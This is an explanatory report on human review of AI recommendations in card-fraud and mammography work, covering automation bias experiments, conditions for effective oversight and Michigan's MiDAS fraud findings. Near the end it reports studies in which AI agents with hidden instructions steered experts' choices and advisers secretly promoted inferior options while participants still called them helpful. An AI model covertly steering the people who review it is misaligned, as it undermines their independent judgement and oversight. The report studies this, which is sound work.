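# Human oversight of AI systems that recommend decisions a person makes

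## When an AI recommends and a person decides

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let people notice, correct and stop the system's errors. For many systems, the most visible arrangement is having a person make the decision. A bank's software marks a card payment as probable fraud, and an analyst blocks the payment or lets it through. A hospital's software outlines a spot on a breast X-ray, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. In this report, a recommendation is any AI output meant to inform a person's decision on a case, whether or not it takes the form of advice. The reviewer is the person who sees the recommendation and decides the case.

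The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in its briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a person to the decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes. What happens to a case before a reviewer opens it helps explain why.

### From data to action

A model turns data into a score, a threshold turns the score into a recommendation, and a reviewer then decides what to do. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes one such process at a large online merchant. A model used what the merchant knew about each payment to score it from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved payments scoring below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those scoring 617 or higher (3.2%). Fraud analysts reviewed the payments in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules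 selected. For each payment, the analyst saw the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the card's history. The analyst then approved the payment, rejected it, or escalated it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. About 15% of the payments in review were fraudulent.

More than four in five payments were therefore decided using two numbers, 500 and 617, before any analyst looked at them. Other firms put more steps between the score and the analyst. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process for banks in which business rules act on the score, an alert goes to the customer first, and a specialist gets the payments that do not qualify for the automated path or whose owners do not answer.

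### The forms a recommendation takes

The simplest AI recommendation is a score or a flag. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) lists radiology software that moves urgent scans up the worklist, marks suspicious areas, ranks possible diagnoses, takes measurements such as the width of the aorta, and drafts the report for a radiologist to sign. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* counted 1,357 AI-enabled devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list, of which 57.5% interpret images or signals and another 28.0% support clinical decisions or make predictions.

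Some AI outputs inform a decision even though they hardly look like recommendations. FDA's *Product Classification*, for example, has an entry for software that helps prioritise images for a clinician's review. A radiologist who knows how the list works will read the first scan differently from the last, because a scan's position is also information.

Newer systems produce far longer outputs. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of language-model agents that investigate a suspicious card payment by querying the transaction database, writing code, drawing and interpreting charts, and writing up the case. In a final step, the model keeps the evidence it rates as most important for the analyst to read. An analyst who gets only a score of 560 has to examine the payment. A finished report lets the analyst check the conclusion against the evidence in it, which the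 system selected.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on which decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device distinguishes software that informs or influences a clinician's decision from software intended to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. This test depends on the maker's intentions, which do not establish whether the output directs users' judgement in practice. That requires empirical evidence. Langlotz's category of "delegation" clearly goes beyond recommendation, because the AI decides which scans need no human reading and no radiologist reads them.

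### Two invented examples

The first example is an invented card-fraud queue. Each day the bank's system flags 400 payments, 60 of them fraudulent, and holds them for an analyst. The AI recommends blocking 70 payments, of which 45 are fraudulent and 25 are honest, and releasing the other 330, of which 315 are honest and 15 are fraudulent. So 40 of its 400 daily recommendations, or 10%, are wrong.

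The second is an invented breast-screening programme. Of 1,000 mammograms (breast X-rays), 6 have cancer. The AI flags 100 mammograms, including 5 of the 6 with cancer. The sixth is among the 900 that the AI did not flag.

Four standard measures describe both. In the table, a "positive" is a fraud or a cancer, and the AI classifies a case as positive when it recommends blocking the payment or flags the mammogram.

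| Measure | Invented fraud queue | Invented screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: share of all cases that are positive | 60 of 400 = 15% | 6 of 1,000 = 0.6% |
| Sensitivity: share of positives that the AI calls positive | 45 of 60 = 75% | 5 of 6 = 83% |
| False positive rate: share of negatives that the AI calls positive | 25 of 340 = 7.4% | 95 of 994 = 9.6% |
| Predictive value: share of positive calls that are right | 45 of 70 = 64% | 5 of 100 = 5% |

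Readers new to this tend to be startled by the last row. The two systems have similar sensitivity and similar false positive rates, yet one is right in about two of every three positive calls and the other in one of every twenty. Nearly all of the gap comes from prevalence, through this relation:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

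The invented fraud system's predictive value would drop from 64% to about 6% if its sensitivity stayed at 75% and its false positive rate at 7.4%, but prevalence fell to the screening programme's 0.6%. When positives are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are positives. A radiologist who dismisses most of the flags may therefore be doing the job well.

The invented screening figures are close to real ones. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran a commercial system on just over a million past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme, where radiologists had found 5.9 cancers per 1,000. The tenth of examinations with the highest scores contained 92.8% of those cancers, and 80.1% of all cancers when the researchers included those found between screening rounds (interval cancers). If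 the system had flagged that tenth, about 6 in every 100 flags would have been correct, by their counts.

In their data, when the AI flags only the top 3% of examinations, about 17 in 100 flags are right, but it now catches 67.0% of all cancers. When it flags the top 1%, about 39 in 100 are right and it catches 50.6%. The same model gives very different recommendations depending on where someone sets the threshold, and that choice depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall.

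Predictive value also changes between the AI's flag and the decision to recall a woman, because people filter the flags. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Where radiologists chose to read with AI support, they recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, and 17.9% of the recalled women had cancer. That percentage describes the radiologists and the AI together, so it is not directly comparable to the 5% in the invented programme, which describes the AI alone.

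### Cases that reach no reviewer

In the invented fraud queue, unlike in the other example, payments that the system doesn't flag go through without an analyst seeing them. This difference matters more than any of the percentages. The 75% sensitivity covers only the payments in the queue, so every figure in the table would be the same whether 10 or 200 frauds fell below the threshold that day.

Banks learn of frauds that raised no alert mostly from their customers. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that the true status of such a payment emerges only if the cardholder reports it, perhaps days later, and some cardholders rarely look at their statements. Even a careful analyst cannot catch fraud in a payment that the system never sends for review.

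Most European countries have two radiologists read every mammogram, according to Hovda and colleagues. If the invented programme did the same, a radiologist might still read the one mammogram with cancer among the 900 unflagged. The missing flag might sway that radiologist, who would at least have the image. Programmes vary in where they place the AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, covers designs that use the AI as a gatekeeper, as an independent reader alongside a radiologist, and as an overlay on the image while the radiologist reads. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's result. They saw it only at the consensus meeting, where they and a program director settled the doubtful cases.

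A programme can also lose this advantage. Hovda and colleagues estimated the effect of having no radiologist read the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores. Sensitivity would fall only slightly, from 76.7% to 75.3%, for much less work. Of the 5,977 cancers that the radiologists had found, 107 were in that 70%. Both radiologists had given 12 of the 107 at least an intermediate suspicion score, so not all of them were borderline images caught by luck. The software also flagged cancers that the radiologists had missed. The 3% of examinations with the highest AI scores included 344 interval cancers, and both radiologists had scored 226 of those mammograms as negative. People and software miss partly different cancers, which is the best reason to use both. But a programme that stops reading its low-scoring mammograms has the same blind spot as the fraud queue.

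### Before the action, after it, or on a sample

Most people picture human oversight as review before the action. The analyst in the invented queue decides while the bank holds the payment, and the radiologist decides before anyone sends a recall letter. A reviewer can prevent the harm outright only at this stage, but review takes time, which is often scarce. In its guidance, the FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation in a critical, time-sensitive task, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time.

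Review after the action can limit damage and correct some errors. How soon it happens depends on how errors are discovered. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working fraud system, where the bank had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Reviewers who start from complaints also miss any errors that nobody complains about.

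The third possibility is to review a sample, and it is the one that can cover cases the AI did not flag. Shuster and colleagues note that working alert systems routinely send analysts some random payments, whatever their score, to find kinds of fraud that the model does not detect. Reviewing a random share of the cases that the AI did not flag, called an unflagged sample, gives an estimate of what it misses. Sampling offers the individual little protection. The EDPS observes that reviewers usually sample decisions already in force, and that a person whose case is not sampled may suffer an error that nobody notices.

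Auditing samples also takes analysts' time. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, studies a system with two thresholds, like the merchant's, in which random audits of automated decisions must show that the automation is justified. In one simulation that assumed stable fraud risk, the method automated 84.4% of events and left 15.6% for analysts to decide, but the audits brought the total review workload to 24.1%. Deng also proves a result that applies well beyond fraud. Because true outcomes arrive late, past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate unless someone assumes a bound on how fast conditions change.

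### Why agreement proves nothing

The analyst in the invented fraud queue has 400 payments to review. The AI recommends releasing 330 of them and is right about 315, or 95%, so it is sensible for the analyst to release such a payment if nothing about it looks odd. The AI recommends blocking the other 70 and is wrong about 25, so those recommendations deserve more suspicion. A good reviewer will still agree with a decent system most of the time. An analyst who never made a mistake would agree with this AI on 360 of the 400 payments, because the AI is right about 360.

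Good and bad reviewers can have the same override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer decides against. Suppose two analysts each override 40 of the AI's 400 recommendations in the invented queue, a rate of 10%. The first overrides exactly the 40 wrong recommendations and gets all 400 payments right. The second picks 40 at random, which on average corrects 4 errors and reverses 36 correct recommendations, leaving 328 payments right. A third analyst, who accepts every recommendation without reading it, gets 360 right, more than the second.

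In the invented screening programme, the measure performs even worse. A perfect reader would agree with the AI on 904 of the 1,000 mammograms. A reader who recalled nobody would agree on 900 and be right about 994 women, but would miss every cancer.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS, which cites the audit, says this could reflect trust in the tool or a lack of independent judgement. The agreement rate alone can't show which. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, officers could have reached 95% agreement by rejecting all the wrong ones or by rejecting only correct ones.

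Measuring a reviewer's contribution requires a comparison with the AI alone. In the invented fraud queue, the AI alone gets 360 payments right, and the reviewer's contribution is how much their decisions raise or lower that number. This would be easy to estimate if analysts formed their own view before seeing the AI's. But they mostly see the output first, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking the evidence themselves. The reviewer who is supposed to catch the AI's 40 errors has usually read all 40 as recommendations before looking at the payments. It is therefore unclear how much a reviewer contributes when the output they are checking strongly influences their judgment.

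## Automation bias and how large it is

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when an analyst in the invented fraud queue blocks an honest payment because the AI recommended blocking it. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist in the invented screening programme passes over the one cancer among the 900 unflagged mammograms.

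Some writers on medical imaging classify the errors by outcome instead. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* uses "commission" for reading a normal mammogram as cancer and "omission" for reading a cancer as normal. The two definitions conflict when an AI rates a cancer as benign and the radiologist agrees. That is an omission by outcome, but an error of commission under the definition above, because the radiologist acted on a wrong recommendation.

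The idea comes from aviation research. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed events that people without an aid noticed. When it gave a wrong instruction, users often followed it even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

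### One released payment, five explanations

A reviewer can agree with a wrong recommendation for reasons other than automation bias. Suppose the system in the invented fraud queue holds a $900 payment for a camera because the shipping address and the buyer's phone are both new. The AI recommends releasing the payment, the analyst releases it, and it turns out to be fraudulent.

| Explanation | What the analyst did | What might have changed the decision |
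|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Took "release" as the answer and never weighed the address and the phone | The same advice from a colleague, which the analyst would have checked |
| Anchoring | Weighed both, but started from the AI's low score and moved too little from it | A different starting score, whoever supplied it |
| Complacency | Stopped opening the device history after weeks of correct recommendations | Fewer competing tasks, or a recent error by the AI |
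| Alert fatigue | Had seen so many honest payments on hold that another hold no longer felt like a warning | Fewer false alarms |
| Justified reliance | Looked at both, knew that honest customers also buy gifts on new phones, and found no reason to doubt advice that is usually right | Better evidence about this payment |

The bank's log would look the same under each explanation. To tell them apart, someone has to change the conditions and see whether the decision changes. If the AI had recommended blocking the camera payment, automation bias would have pushed the analyst towards blocking it, but alert fatigue might still have led the analyst to release it. Complacency is harder to separate from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey treated the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

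Relying on an AI is not a bias when the reliance is justified. The AI in the invented queue is usually but not always right when it recommends release, so an analyst who follows it after a reasonable check will sometimes let a fraud through. Appropriate reliance means following recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, but a reviewer cannot always tell which is which from the evidence on the screen. A single followed error therefore does not show whether the analyst is biased. To measure bias, researchers need many cases and control over what the reviewer sees.

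### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct and served as training. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

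When the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, they did so 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% of the time, respectively. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the study. Their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 60 points lower for the inexperienced group.

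These numbers compare the radiologists' performance with correct and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how far wrong suggestions lowered it below their unaided performance. For example, a radiologist might classify 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, 80% with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. The gap would be 60 points, but 20 of those would be improvement from correct suggestions and only 40 would be harm from wrong ones.

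It is also unclear whether the radiologists read the same mammograms with correct and wrong suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, says the images were identical, but HealthDay News (2023) describes only a training set of 10 and a second set of 40, in which 12 suggestions were wrong. To compare identical images, the researchers would have had to rotate the wrong suggestions so that each mammogram came with a correct suggestion for some radiologists and a wrong one for others. Without rotation, the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to classify than the other 28. Difficulty probably could not explain the whole 60-point gap, but it could explain part of it.

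### The same brain scans with and without AI

A smaller study avoids both problems. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without. The AI had marked at least one healthy spot as an aneurysm on half of the scans. Each radiologist rated the same spots in both sessions, so differences in difficulty between spots cannot explain a change in the ratings.

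The three inexperienced readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. Without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the wrongly marked spot. With the AI, they were certain in 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three moderately experienced readers were certain in 18 readings without the AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

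The software also helped the people it misled. Inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the AI. Their specificity, the share of scans without an aneurysm that they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance in such a small study. The readers overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm was worse than a false alarm, and by that standard the inexperienced readers were better off with the software. All nine readers also took less time per scan with the AI, averaging 136 seconds instead of 179.

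Kim and colleagues probably made the readers more trusting of the AI by first showing them five cases it had got right, partly to build trust, and then telling them to look at its marks before the original images. A radiologist who normally looks at the images first might follow fewer false marks.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up on an AI finding even if they doubted it. This differs from automation bias, because a radiologist who examines the artery, doubts the AI's mark and orders a scan anyway has checked the evidence and is acting on concern about liability. A count of follow-up scans would not separate these scans from those caused by automation bias, but training radiologists to check more carefully would not prevent the scans ordered for legal reasons.

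The figures for false marks measure only errors of commission. Many of the readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. That attitude would be expected to lead to errors of omission. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer. He also warns that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

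### Wrong risk estimates and the plans that followed

An AI could influence how a person classifies a finding or what they decide to do about it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested both with 20 radiology residents and 15 fictional breast cases. The residents read a written description of each case, without images, and a line giving the AI's estimate of the cancer risk and its interpretation. The estimate was sound in one version of each case and in the wrong risk band in the other, and each resident saw only one version of each case. The residents then chose a BI-RADS category and a plan, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

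Early-stage residents chose the right plan in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For descriptions of cancer, the rate fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with sound ones (90.7%). Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3 for early-stage residents.

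The early-stage residents' plans worsened more than their classifications, which fell from 57.3% correct to 38.7%. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues infer that a trainee can identify a lesion correctly and still let a wrong estimate sway the plan. If so, oversight that checks only the classification would miss the error. The evidence is thin, though, because group averages do not show which residents got one step right and the other wrong.

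The breakdown by type of case allows a rough check. When the AI's estimates for intermediate-risk cases were wrong, early-stage residents gave the right category in 52% of answers and the right plan in 40%, so at least 12% of answers (3 of 25) combined a right category with a wrong plan. With sound estimates, the minimum was 1 of 25. For descriptions of cancer, by contrast, wrong estimates were followed by the right category in only 16% of answers but the right plan in 48%. These averages cannot show whether the AI's estimates led residents to pair a right category with a wrong plan.

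### Simulated systems and frequent errors

The breast imaging experiments used made-up recommendations, which let researchers decide exactly when the AI was wrong and make its errors easier or harder to notice than real ones. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used wrong estimates that differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. An advanced resident who rejects an 80-point error might well accept a 15-point error.

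The AI in these studies was also wrong often. In Dratsch and colleagues' main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and in the breast simulation half of the estimates were. Few hospitals would knowingly keep a system that was wrong this often, but some kinds of error are this common. In the invented screening programme, 95 of every 100 flags are false alarms, so a set of scans in which half carry a false mark isn't extreme for a screening tool. Models can also fail in use after doing well in tests. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a real model that had performed well on its laboratory images of arms and hands but was right on 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital.

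Experiments with frequent errors may understate how readily people follow a rare error from a system that has been right for months, because a reader who notices several bad suggestions may start to distrust the rest. Trust fell among the 94 students and radiographers over the course of Rainey and colleagues' study. Experiments may also overstate the problem, because no patient is at risk and people may check more carefully when a mistake would hurt someone.

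The groups were also small, and three very experienced readers who did not change their ratings are weak evidence that experience protects radiologists in general, especially when Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced group lost 37 points. Evidence from other studies is mixed too. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals do a data-science assignment with an AI agent. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less of it. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after they were told the system was unreliable.

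A study that used a real commercial AI system, and let readers answer before seeing its output, found much smaller changes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents each classified 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw their earlier answers alongside the system's output and could revise them. They changed 9.7% of the 2,230 classifications. They recognised 72.0% of the suspicious cases before seeing the output and 82.3% after, measured against the consensus of two experts.

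That 9.7% is a share of all readings, including the many in which the AI gave no reason to change anything, so it isn't comparable with the share of wrong suggestions that other radiologists followed. The residents could also see their first answers, so any anchoring was partly to their own judgement. No group looked again without AI, so some of the changes may come from the second look. Cîrlig and colleagues did ask for reasons, and one option was "trust in AI over initial judgment", which is close to a definition of automation bias.

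For a bank or a hospital, the damage depends on how often the system is wrong and how often reviewers follow it. Suppose the analysts in the invented fraud queue caught wrong recommendations as often as Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced radiologists did. Of the AI's 40 daily errors, about 22 would get past review. At the least experienced group's rate, 32 would. Nobody has shown that fraud analysts behave like radiologists, and blocking a payment is a simpler choice than picking a BI-RADS category. Still, reviewers could undo part of an improvement in the AI by catching a smaller share of its errors. If the bank halved the AI's errors to 20 a day, about 11 would get past review at the most experienced group's rate, but about 15 would if the analysts then caught only half as large a share.

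### A wrong mark from a colleague or from an AI

Anchoring is a possible explanation for the results of all these studies. A radiologist might favour any category already on the screen, whether it came from software or a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this directly in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by changing only the label on a piece of advice.

Researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others read that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct and the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was harsh. For others, one was correct and the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, so a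 teacher who simply accepted the 5 would be 3 points off.

When teachers saw the harsh mark, a 5, their own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between teachers and places, the gap between the labels was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which Goulas and colleagues report as a 22% increase. With the lenient mark, the label made no detectable difference.

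The AI label increased deference, but most of the error occurred without it. Even when the harsh mark carried a colleague's name and came with a checklist, teachers left an average error almost half as large as the original. Some of that is presumably anchoring, and some may be ordinary variation in how strictly teachers mark, which can't be ruled out because no group graded the work without first seeing a 5. In either case, studies that never vary the source of the advice are likely to overstate automation bias by including effects that a human colleague's advice would also have produced.

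The reason a harsh AI mark carries more weight than a lenient one is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But teachers in their study rated the AI as less able than the human colleague whether its mark was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. The researchers collected these ratings after the teachers had graded, and they present this explanation as suggestive. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

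### Rejecting correct recommendations

Reviewers can also make the opposite error and ignore a system that is right. Five radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The Greek experiment did not show this effect. Teachers thought poorly of the lenient AI, but their final marks were about as far from the fair mark as those of teachers who believed a colleague had been lenient.

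In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors working through written diagnostic problems scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected good answers, asked the model poor questions, or hardly used it, and the scores do not show which. In mammography, however, the large randomised MASAI trial found more cancers with AI support than without, so doctors can make use of a system's output in some settings.

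Aversion is especially hard to recognise where most flags are wrong. A radiologist in the invented screening programme should dismiss 95 of the 100 flags. If the radiologist dismisses one of the five flagged cancers out of habit, that error looks the same as the 95 correct dismissals until the cancer shows up some other way. Warning radiologists to trust the AI less could reduce errors of commission but make this error more common. A programme to reduce automation bias therefore has to count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

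### Whether people notice the influence

If reviewers knew when a recommendation had swayed them, they could correct for it, or at least report it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) examined whether experienced analysts could tell. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concerns Anthropic's own coding agent.

Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of what causes what, estimated whether an advice service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it. The analysis involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For every participant and every choice, a coin flip decided which option an AI agent would favour. The participants did not know this. The agent argued honestly for its side, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute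 folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), its hidden instructions told it not to distort the data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. About 86% of participants chose option A when the agent favoured it and about 14% did when it favoured option B, a difference of 72 percentage points. People who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was 17 points, but this estimate is much less certain and could be due to chance.

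The experiment shows that a second opinion formed while working with the agent is hardly independent of it. If fifty analysts agree on a method after working with the same agent, their agreement may reflect little more than that agent's tendency to recommend it. The experiment did not test whether experts follow errors, because neither option was wrong, and someone who adopts a reasonable method after hearing a good argument for it hasn't necessarily failed to check anything. The agent also seems to have improved the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI and 6% had them with it.

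When the researchers later asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated points that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have known that the agent influenced them, since people who justify a method normally give reasons for it without explaining where they first heard them, and these participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. The results also call for some caution because, as KIberblick points out, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

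Whether or not the participants were aware of the influence, a written justification that never mentions the AI is poor evidence that the reviewer reached the decision independently. Many organisations ask reviewers for a written justification, and an analyst in the invented fraud queue could fill in the box with the AI's reasons and believe them.

Asking people whether an AI helped them doesn't reliably reveal whether it misled them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which AI advisers secretly promoted inferior options. The advice multiplied the odds that participants preferred an inferior option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one.

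People seem to have some sense of how much they rely on a system. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of an AI that gave biased advice. Most noticed that the AI made errors (93% of those who had been warned and 81.6% of those who had not). Those who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to report following the AI more, with a correlation of 0.49, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. A bank could use such self-reports to spot a team that relies heavily on the AI, but they would be a poor basis for judging any one analyst.

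## What separates a real human decision from a nominal one

An analyst who clicks "release" on a payment makes a real decision only if they could have blocked it, knew enough to tell which choice was right, and would have blocked it if the evidence had pointed that way. Researchers and lawmakers have tried to define what makes a decision like this real, and their definitions can be tested against two notorious American systems.

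### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and gives four conditions for a person to do that reliably. The first is causal power, meaning that the person's action can change the system or its effects. A person lacks this if the stop button does nothing or the organisation ignores their objections by default. The second is epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see what could go wrong and what would help. The third is self-control, the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests.

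On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An organisation that withholds information or authority from its reviewers therefore cannot fairly blame them for the errors they let through.

The bank in the invented fraud queue could break each condition separately. If held payments went through automatically after two minutes, analysts could not stop any they had not opened by then. If one analyst had to clear all 400 payments in an eight-hour shift, that analyst would have 72 seconds for each, which may be too little to compare the addresses, the device and the card's history. After several hours, the analyst's attention would probably slip. A bonus based on the number of payments cleared would reward analysts for agreeing quickly.

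According to Sterz and colleagues, automation bias weakens every condition except causal power, so a reviewer with full authority to override a recommendation can still be a reviewer in name only. They also warn that accountability can backfire, because people who have to file a report whenever they override a recommendation may accept one they doubt.

Sterz and colleagues also warn that someone who both uses a system and oversees it, as every reviewer discussed here does, may have conflicting interests. Their example is a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview while also guarding against unfair rankings. Correcting an unfair ranking may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting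 interests.

The definition is deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power a reviewer needs, so the bank cannot use it to decide whether 72 seconds is enough. It also describes a capacity rather than a result, so a reviewer could meet all four conditions and still miss a well-disguised fraud. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also turn the conditions into questions an organisation can check. Does the reviewer have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly? Can the reviewer act, and is the action feasible at that moment?

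The paper also divides oversight into several layers. In real time, an analyst corrects individual recommendations. At the systemic layer, someone reviews many cases together and changes the model, the threshold or the workflow. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. In the invented fraud queue, a manager who learns from customers' complaints that too many frauds go unflagged could lower the threshold. An analyst who overrides the same mistake fifty times helps fifty customers but doesn't prevent the next error unless they tell someone who can change the system.

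### Michigan's unemployment-fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits and to assess penalties. MiDAS made some fraud findings alone and referred other cases it had started to an investigator. The state later reviewed both kinds of case, which allows a rare comparison of error rates with and without an investigator.

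The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, or about 70% overall. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still gives 93% as the system's error rate for the whole period.

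The 41-point gap does not measure what the investigators contributed, because the state did not refer cases to them at random, and the referred cases may have involved stronger evidence from the start. But the 44% error rate is damning even without a comparison, because nearly half of the fraud findings were wrong although a person had been involved.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, covers 14,454 cases that had "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from a full investigation to a glance. In 72% of the reversed determinations, the agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other eight. The average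 is $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so the worker appears to have hidden eight weeks of earnings.

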